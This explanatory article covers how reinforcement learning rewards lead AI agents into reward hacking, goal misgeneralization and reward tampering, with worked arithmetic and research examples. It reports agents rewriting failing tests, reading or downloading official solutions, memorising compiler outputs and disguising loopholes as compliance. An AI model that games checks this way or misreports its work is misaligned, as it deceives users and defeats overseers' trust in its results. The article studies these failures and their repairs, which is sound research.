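# How reward-driven learning can lead AI agents into unhealthy or antisocial behaviour

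## Reward, learning and what counts as unhealthy or antisocial behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program tries something, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed these methods on games and control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and since about 2019 they have also applied them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. If the score captures what the designers wanted, training usually brings the program closer to it. If it doesn't, the program can learn to repeat one rewarded act until everything else suffers, or to deceive the people it works for.

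### Agents, returns and prediction errors

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the current situation (the *state*), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number set by a rule called the *reward function*. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the agent switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

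What the agent learns to maximise is the reward summed over time, not the next reward alone. The usual form of that sum is the *discounted return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, receiving one point per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points. This matters for compulsive behaviour because an agent that maximises this return will pass up an immediate prize of 9 points that ends the game if it can instead keep collecting single points for ever. With γ = 0.99, the prize would have to exceed 100 points for the agent to take it. The learning has worked correctly in such a case, but the designers may not have calculated which behaviour the rewards favour.

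Since an agent can't know its future return, many methods have it keep a running guess for each state, the *value estimate* V. The simplest way to improve the guess is to compare it with a slightly later one:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V′ is the estimate for the next state, and α is a step size that sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey. Five minutes later the commuter reaches the car, sees rain, and expects another 35 minutes. Let the "reward" be minutes elapsed, with γ = 1. Then r + γV′ is 5 + 35 = 40, the prediction error is 40 − 30 = 10, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for "leaving the office" rises from 30 to 35. The commuter can update this estimate before getting home by treating the later estimate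 as better than the earlier one. If the two had agreed, the error would have been zero and the estimate would not have changed.

Other methods adjust the policy directly. A *policy-gradient* update changes the adjustable numbers inside the policy (in a neural network, its weights). After the agent acts and receives a return, the update shifts the weights to make that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the return. In practice, developers usually subtract an average first, so that better-than-usual actions become more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely. The update doesn't account for how the agent obtained the return, so a point that the thermostat gets by heating the room counts the same as a point it gets by heating only the sensor.

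### Where the number comes from

In a board game, a few lines of code can define the reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody can write such code for "a helpful answer", so developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The standard formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. An answer that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model is then trained on the reward model's scores, with no person judging its answers. Some developers also replace the human raters with another AI system. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the AI judge's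 blind spots.

When an answer can be checked, a program can grade it by running software tests or comparing the final number with the known solution. The model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) finished its training on checks of this kind alone because its developers wanted to avoid a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Such checks are narrow, and one that covers only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented working.

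Mixed rewards are common. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, combines a learned reward model with a hand-written penalty that lowers the score of over-long answers. The reward model was an unreliable grader (a program, learned model or person that assigns the score) for a more varied set of prompts. When the developers tried those prompts, reward rose slowly while the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. They left out prompts with complicated constraints because the reward model could not tell whether an answer had met them.

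The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward function captures it. The *proxy reward* is the number that training uses. Wang and colleagues define *reward misspecification* as a proxy that fails to preserve the order in which the designers would rank the outcomes. A reward model that gave every answer five points too many would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same, but one that ranked an invented citation above an honest "I don't know" would train the language model to invent citations. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gets a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

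Some goals may not be expressible as a single number. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk below some limit. Its best policy may be to decide at random whether to forage, doing so half the time. A problem that consists only of maximising expected reward always has a best policy with no randomness, so no reward of that kind can express the animal's goal, even if whoever designs the reward makes no mistakes.

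### Imitation first, reward second

A language model does not start from random behaviour as the thermostat did. Developers first train it to imitate text by predicting the next fragment across a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. They then train it in the same way on examples of questions with good answers. In Lambert's example, a model that has completed only the first stage may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", but after the second stage it produces the answer, Paris.

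*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the usual final stage of training, aimed either at human preferences or at particular skills such as mathematics and the use of software tools. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used a few tens of thousands of prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the training effort. By Lambert's figures, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for the earlier text-prediction stage, and he reports that later models have used much more for reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one final model (Kimi K3 had nine specialists). If reward taught one specialist a habit, the final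 model can presumably acquire it by imitating that specialist.

In standard preference training, the "action" is a whole answer, which receives a single score, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer. This training usually does not discount rewards. The endless-points problem in the arithmetic above therefore has no direct counterpart in single-answer chat training, though it can return when a model works through long tasks in many steps.

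Because the starting model is already capable, developers also try to keep reward from pulling it too far away. They maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how much the two policies' output probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. This limits movement of any sort, good or bad, which makes it a poor measure of *drift*: a change in behaviour over the course of training, away from what the designers wanted. A model that stops rambling and starts answering has moved a long way, and nobody minds. A model that learns to cheat on one rare type of task may hardly have moved at all. Nor does bad behaviour in a finished model prove drift. Human writing is full of flattery, threats and lies, and a model can pick those up by imitation before it has received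 any reward. Showing that reward did it takes a comparison of the model before and after.

### A wrong reward, a wrong aim, a broken channel

Suppose a thermostat agent is rewarded for keeping its sensor at 70 degrees, but the sensor is in the hall and the designers care about the bedrooms. The agent can get a perfect score all winter by keeping the hall at 70 while the bedrooms freeze. The fault is in the reward, and the designers can fix it by basing it on the bedroom temperature instead.

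An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is exactly right. The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which an agent playing a simple video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned "go to the end", which had earned the same reward in training as "get the coin". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected further examples from several kinds of deep-learning system and stressed that such agents pursue the wrong goal competently, unlike an agent that loses its skills in a new level and bumps into walls. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better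 model of the world would help the clumsy agent but could make the competent one worse, because it would plan more ably towards the wrong goal. Moving the coin around during training might have helped the coin agent, but rewriting the reward would not have.

*Reward tampering* is interference with the mechanism that delivers the reward. For example, a thermostat could blow warm air at its own sensor, or a coding agent could edit the file that records its test results. The first fix is to put the sensor or file out of the agent's reach.

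Researchers disagree on how to distinguish flawed rewards, wrongly learned goals and reward tampering. Wang and colleagues treat wrongly learned goals and tampering as near-synonyms of reward hacking, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learned to pursue the reward signal itself. In a related pattern, called reward-seeking, a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. If the reward is the number of tests passed and an agent with permission to edit the tests does so, one engineer might call this tampering and another might call the reward badly written. An agent can also have both a flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal, and it may be hard to tell from its behaviour which one caused a given act. For example, InstructGPT gave competent answers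 to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. One published conjecture attributes this to a wrongly learned goal rather than a faulty reward. Distinguishing the three failures is still useful because flawed rewards call for better rewards, wrongly learned goals for more varied training, and tampering for a protected reward channel.

### Unhealthy and antisocial conduct

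*Unhealthy behaviour* means compulsive or unbalanced pursuit of one thing that damages the agent's own functioning or the wider task. For example, a battery-powered robot might earn a point for each empty drinks can it picks up and lose three points whenever staff have to rescue it with a flat battery. If the penalty is removed, the robot's best policy becomes never going back to recharge, because it loses no points when its battery dies and someone will carry it to the charger anyway. It then scores very well while repeatedly running out of power. The game-playing agent that circles for bonus points and never finishes its boat race is another example.

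*Antisocial behaviour* means conduct that harms, deceives or exploits people or other agents. For example, a coding agent behaves antisocially if it cannot fix a bug, rewrites the failing test so that it passes, and tells the user that the software now works. The user then relies on broken software. "Unhealthy" and "antisocial" both describe conduct and are not diagnoses or claims about feelings. The same act can be both.

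Calling the robot addicted or the coding agent sociopathic would be misleading. Addiction in a person typically involves craving, and carrying on at the expense of other things the person cares about. The robot has nothing else at stake, and its behaviour is the correct solution to a reward function that counts cans, rather than a loss of control. "Addicted" implies that the fault is inside the agent, when it lies in a missing line of code. "Sociopathic" implies an absence of remorse and a lasting character that shows itself across many situations, and one rewritten test is not evidence of either. Using the label also assumes that cheating in a narrow task spreads to unrelated conduct, which experiments would have to establish.

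The comparison with animals still has some basis. The prediction-error update closely resembles parts of psychologists' models of animal conditioning, and neuroscientists use it to model part of the brain's reward system, so some of the similarities may be more than shared vocabulary. The main difference is the source of the reward. Hamidi and Deacon observe that an engineer supplies it in AI research, while in animals it comes from evolution, through bodily needs that have limits. Those needs are the model for homeostatic reward, which penalises excess as well as lack. An engineer can edit the robot's reward function to include the battery again, then retrain the robot.

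## How a reward function comes to measure the wrong thing

Designers usually train on a proxy because it is easier to measure than the intended goal, or because an agent learns from it faster. Most of the resulting problems start with a choice that seemed sensible at the time. Two early examples involve a racing game and a robot arm.

### The boat and the brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players generally try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

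The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear a while after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally. Like the agent that passes up a 9-point prize to keep collecting single points, it had correctly solved the problem its reward defined.

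*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which is extra reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning every state a number for how close it is to the goal and rewarding only changes in that number. Ignoring discounting, a boat going in circles would then lose as much reward as it gained on each lap. The lagoon targets, however, gave points on every lap and never subtracted any.

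The robot arm also went wrong because of shaping. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, the arm never learned the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped whenever it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that only a brick in the gripper could be that high.

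But a program has to measure height at a particular point on the brick, and in one version the researchers mistakenly chose the bottom face, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Turning the brick over raises that face, so the arm flipped the brick and collected the reward without picking anything up. In another failure, the arm held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The version that finally worked added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

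By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases. In one, a flaw in the physics simulation let a robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a human example, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the ratings. The general observation is called *Goodhart's law*, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Taken literally, this is too strong, because many agents learn useful things from imperfect rewards. It also doesn't help a designer predict which measures will fail.

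### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, narrow scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied that question by deliberately writing faulty rewards. They trained agents on nine of these proxy rewards across four simulated environments. For each proxy they also wrote a *true reward*, a formula that represents the intended goal and plays no part in training, so that they could track the two separately.

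They sort the faults into three kinds. *Misweighting* means that the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. If traffic planners want short journeys and gentle acceleration (which saves fuel), a proxy that gives too little weight to acceleration will shorten journeys but increase emissions. An *ontological* misspecification replaces the quantity that matters with another that seems to express the same idea. Congestion, for example, could mean long journeys or low average speed, and one can improve without the other. Human approval is another such substitute. A fault of *scope* means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as the thermostat with its sensor in the hall did. A city that monitors speed only on its highways can improve its figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

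Software tests used as rewards today are narrow in scope because they check only a few examples of what a program should do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a coding model's training data. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described.

The table below lists the nine proxies and their results. The last two columns show what happened as Pan and colleagues made the agents' neural networks larger.

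| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No | No |
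| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Smooth movement counts for too little | Weights | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | Quantity | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Quantity | Yes | No |

One of the four misweighted proxies did damage, compared with three of the four that used the wrong quantity. This fits the intuition that a term with too little weight still gives the agent some incentive in the right direction, which a missing term does not, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish it.

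### More capable agents, worse results

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving and the agent sets the acceleration of a few others. It observes only its own cars and the cars right next to them. The pandemic simulator has a population modelled on that of Austin, Texas. Each day the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. River Raid is an old Atari game about flying a plane over a river. In the glucose simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

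The main experiment kept each proxy fixed and varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned lower true reward, typically while their proxy reward rose. With four of those five, true reward dropped abruptly at a particular network size, a change the researchers call a *phase transition*.

Size is a crude measure of ability, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things. When they trained River Raid agents for longer, the true reward rose and then declined, although the proxy had looked harmless in the size experiment. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and it got a similar proxy reward but a slightly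 lower true reward.

The clearest case is the traffic agent whose reward is average speed. It controls cars on a ramp that have to join a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Stopping can raise the average speed because the cars already on the highway go faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the 2 merge, everybody drives at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If they stay put, the 18 can drive at 25, and the average over all 20 cars is 22.5. But the average journey takes longer. Over one kilometre, every car takes 50 seconds if the 2 merge. If they don't, 18 cars take 40 seconds and the other 2 are still on the ramp after five minutes, so the average is at least 66 seconds.

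This is an early example of antisocial conduct in the sense used here, because the agent improves its score by stranding a minority of travellers. If its cars block the ramp, nobody behind them can join the highway either. The training didn't reward harming anyone, but the passengers on the ramp counted for very little in the average. The agent drove slightly clumsily at first and began obstructing traffic when it was made more capable.

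The pandemic agent's shift was subtler. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before infections were visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy reward, which covered health and the economy, but the true reward also counted the political damage from shutting things down while hospitals looked empty. Some readers may still think the early restrictions were the right choice.

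The glucose result raises the same doubt more sharply. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as expected cost, from the viewpoint of a patient short of money. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, one avoided visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same simulator but treats health as the true objective and cost as the faulty proxy. The "true reward" in these experiments is therefore whatever the researchers chose. The traffic result is more convincing partly because hardly anyone would consider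 leaving cars stranded a good outcome.

Pan and colleagues found a counterexample in the game River Raid. They rewarded agents for keeping the plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more, so the wrong reward did no harm. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything.

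An obvious way to try to predict these failures is to check whether the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation in agents at the very start of training and at their best proxy score. It was strongly positive in most cases, including cases where the agent went on to hack the reward. Only the average-speed proxy on the merging road had a negative correlation. A proxy can track the goal well across ordinary behaviour and still fail on the unusual behaviour that earns the highest scores.

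They also tried automatic detectors, which compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. The detectors scored from 45% to 89%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues approached the problem mathematically. They asked when a designer can be certain that raising the proxy reward will never lower the true one. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

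J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function is hackable if an agent can switch from one policy to another and improve its proxy return while doing worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true reward functions are *unhackable*. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that the true reward function scores differently.

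Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each at one point. Proxy A rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Proxy B rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
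| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Proxy A reverses the top two rows by scoring one clean room higher than two. Proxy B ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's order. In this house, leaving things out is harmless as long as together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy keeps. This condition is easy to break. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that values them equally ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3).

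Proxy B is also safe only while the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose it can act at random, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. Its expected true reward is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its expected proxy reward is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cleaning the attic every day earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. The proxy now ranks the attic plan higher, although the owner gets much less from it. This can happen whenever a non-constant proxy gives equal scores to policies of different true value, because a little randomness is enough to give the worse policy the higher score.

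Because randomness rules out ties of this kind, very few proxies are unhackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant. Skalse and colleagues prove this even for policies that make a fresh choice at each step. Their proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. A proxy with an identical ranking doesn't simplify the true reward, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward.

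Restricting the policies can help, but some natural restrictions don't. The result still holds for only the policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still contain a continuous range of policies. But a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they tie, and the reward function that ties them is the proxy. A designer would still have to find this proxy, which is hard without knowing the true reward.

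The definition of hackability is very strict, as its inventors acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if no training run would ever come near either policy. The inventors note that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so a proxy that undervalues that outcome does little harm. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't imply that hacking will occur, and by itself it can't explain why five of Pan's proxies failed and four did not.

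*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a more forgiving test. An agent trained on a proxy is reward hacking only if it does worse, by the true reward, than a base policy such as ordinary human driving. By this test, the traffic agent is reward hacking. If no choice of proxy can be certain to prevent this, the remaining options are to limit which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises. Developers of language models try to limit optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy.

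### Fixing the reward after the fact

Engineers can reasonably reply that they watch their agents, notice the absurd behaviour and correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this cycle as common practice, and the brick-stacking arm shows that it can succeed.

Their own method automates the cycle. It shows a judge pairs of runs, one from the agent trained on the faulty proxy and one from a reference policy (in traffic, an imitation of human drivers). From the judge's choices it learns a correction to the proxy, which mostly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy had rewarded too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and on a small puzzle about watering tomatoes. In all four, agents trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic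 and pandemic simulators, but performance eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulator.

The judge in these experiments was a program that calculated its answers, with some noise, from the true reward, which is more information than people may have in practice. A burning boat is easy to spot, but Pan and colleagues point out that people managing real traffic or a real epidemic may see the true outcome only occasionally. A sudden shift in the agent's behaviour makes the problem even harder to catch, because the designers may have tested the proxy on an agent too weak to exploit it.

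Coding agents give the best current evidence, because researchers can check afterwards whether the software works. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks that contained ordinary shortcuts, such as a file of answers left near the input data. Closing off such files and checking results more strictly cut the share of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before, within the margin of error. Without these patches, all 13 models cheated more when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. Two models that never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Each of those two increases is too small to mean much alone, but the pattern across models suggests that an absence of cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence that the tasks need no patching.

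Repairs made only before training can miss faults that an agent discovers later. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that had already seen examples of cheating. It rarely cheated for about 50 training steps, then cheated much more often as training strengthened the shortcuts. The cheating rate over the whole run was 36.9%. When a second model repaired the tests during training, the rate was 0.06%, and the share of fresh tasks solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Withholding reward from cheats caught by the same detector, without repairing the tests, kept cheating almost as low (0.14%), but the model solved fewer fresh tasks (38.3%).

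On a larger scale, developers have to keep fixing tasks as agents find new ways to score without solving them. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) merged 305 fixes into 114 sets of training tasks during the single run described in *Avalon-M1*. In some coding tasks, the agents had been reading the official solution in the project's stored history. After the developers removed it, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit fetched the project's code or the solution from the internet instead. Those 24 attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

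Another task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. The developers knew that an agent might memorise the right outputs for the visible test programs, so they also tested each compiler on copies of those programs with different names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the visible programs and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate attempt scored 289. Zarov and colleagues regard newly generated test programs as the only complete fix, and their advice is to "close the property, not the symptom". Some of their checks were so strict that they also blocked legitimate work.

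Other developers report much the same. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found varied exploits within the same tasks, so blocking one could leave others open. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes having an agent search for exploits until it could find no more in any environment. This is about as thorough as patching before training can be, but it only catches exploits that particular agent is able to find.

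Patches work worst when they forbid particular wording but leave the underlying incentive in place. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well under simulated rules for areas such as airline tickets and drug patents. Whenever a model found a loophole, the system added a written rule against it, and strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. The researchers continued this process for 100 rounds in five environments. Scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding new loopholes, and later strategies often kept the old mechanism while sounding more compliant. The set-up encouraged this to some extent, since it gave extra reward for beating the previous best score. Another AI model also played the institution, so Liu and colleagues present the result as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real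 economic damage.

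## How training finds and strengthens a rewarded shortcut

A loophole in a reward has no effect until the agent tries it, usually by chance. If the shortcut gets more reward than the agent's other behaviour, the update makes the agent use it more often, and later updates strengthen it further. Honest work becomes a smaller share of what the agent does, so the agent also gets less practice at it. Wang and colleagues call this search pressure *optimisation amplification* and expect it to grow with the ability of the model being trained.

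### From 1% to more than half in nine updates

Suppose a coding agent can either do a task honestly or take a shortcut that never solves it. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.40. The shortcut passes 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.95. At the start of training, the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts, so the odds of the shortcut against honest work are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.

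A convenient idealisation of training is the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its weights change. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds by e raised to the difference in reward:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.95 − 0.40) = old odds × 1.73

| Updates | Attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward | Tasks really solved |
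|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.43 | 38% |
| 6 | 21% | 0.52 | 31% |
| 9 | 59% | 0.72 | 16% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.88 | 5% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.94 | 1% |

At the ninth update, the agent starts taking the shortcut more than half the time. Average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the run was going well.

An ordinary policy gradient starts more slowly, because a choice the agent rarely makes contributes little to the update. If the policy's only adjustable number is the log odds of taking the shortcut, an agent trained with ordinary steps of size 1 needs about 200 updates to take the shortcut half the time, and about 150 of those pass before it does so 5% of the time. Cheating in Lu and colleagues' small coding model followed roughly this pattern, with a late surge.

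The speed depends on the difference between the two rewards, not on the shortcut's reward alone. If honest work earned 0.90, the shortcut would need 92 natural-gradient updates to pass one half, and if honest work earned more than 0.95, the shortcut would die out. In real training, unlike in this example, honest work can also improve. Whether it improves fast enough to keep up with the shortcut depends partly on how hard the tasks are.

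Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this with two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They trained the models on programming problems and deliberately left the tests editable, but did not tell the models to edit them. In the first ten or so steps, both models often tried to tamper with the tests but usually gained nothing by it. They then returned to writing real solutions for about 15 steps. Few of those solutions passed because the problems were too hard for the models, and from about step 25 they went back to tampering and succeeded. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

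When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering. Llama solved fewer of them and did return to tampering. The researchers then capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to tampering. This is good evidence that models start tampering partly because honest solutions earn little reward, at least when the models are small and the grader is unusually exposed.

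### Exploration and feedback

An agent can't learn from a shortcut it never tries. The experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) use 512 answers per update, eight for each of 64 prompts. A shortcut that the model takes 1% of the time would turn up about five times per update. One taken once in 100,000 attempts would turn up about once in 200 updates, and the model might never try it in a short run.

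More exploration might therefore make matters worse, but it can also help if the agent has settled on a shortcut before discovering a better honest method. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this with language models acting in gridworlds, which are small tile-based test environments. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the model from settling on the unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it. An *entropy bonus*, which is extra reward for keeping choices varied, made the model's output incoherent at a high setting.

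Once a shortcut is common, it can speed up its own growth. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model with an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. As training went on, the checker accepted more of the model's answers even though fewer of the model's answers were correct, so a growing share of the accepted answers were wrong.

Their analysis gives the condition for such a fall. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) is the share of correct answers. Correctness falls whenever

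p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is what the model loses as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is what it gains because the checker accepts more answers overall. Two forces change q. One raises it in proportion to q itself, because each update reinforces errors more when they make up more of the rewarded answers. The other depends on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors. This second force can raise or lower q, and if it lowers q strongly enough, the share of errors shrinks, so a flawed checker doesn't always ruin the model.

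Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the checker's verdicts, even with every answer and all the model's weights, because the whole record would look the same if the accepted answers were all correct. Somebody has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Under the usual penalty on language models, β times the distance from the starting policy, the best policy has a known form, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces back to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are scaled to add up to 1. For the coding agent this gives

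odds of the shortcut = 0.0101 × e^(0.55/β)

The agent ends up taking the shortcut about 71% of the time at β = 0.1, half the time at a β of about 0.12, and about 3% of the time at β = 0.5. A developer can't calculate the β that gives one half without knowing both how tempting the shortcut is and how common it was at the start.

The formula has no term for honesty, so if the 0.95 belonged to a better honest method that the agent initially used in 1% of attempts, the numbers would be identical, and β = 0.5 would hold that method at 3% too. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to such penalties and to early stopping, which limit how much the model can gain whether the reward is earned or hacked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that a strong penalty is safe only in that it keeps the agent near its starting policy, which is a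 good result only if that policy was already good.

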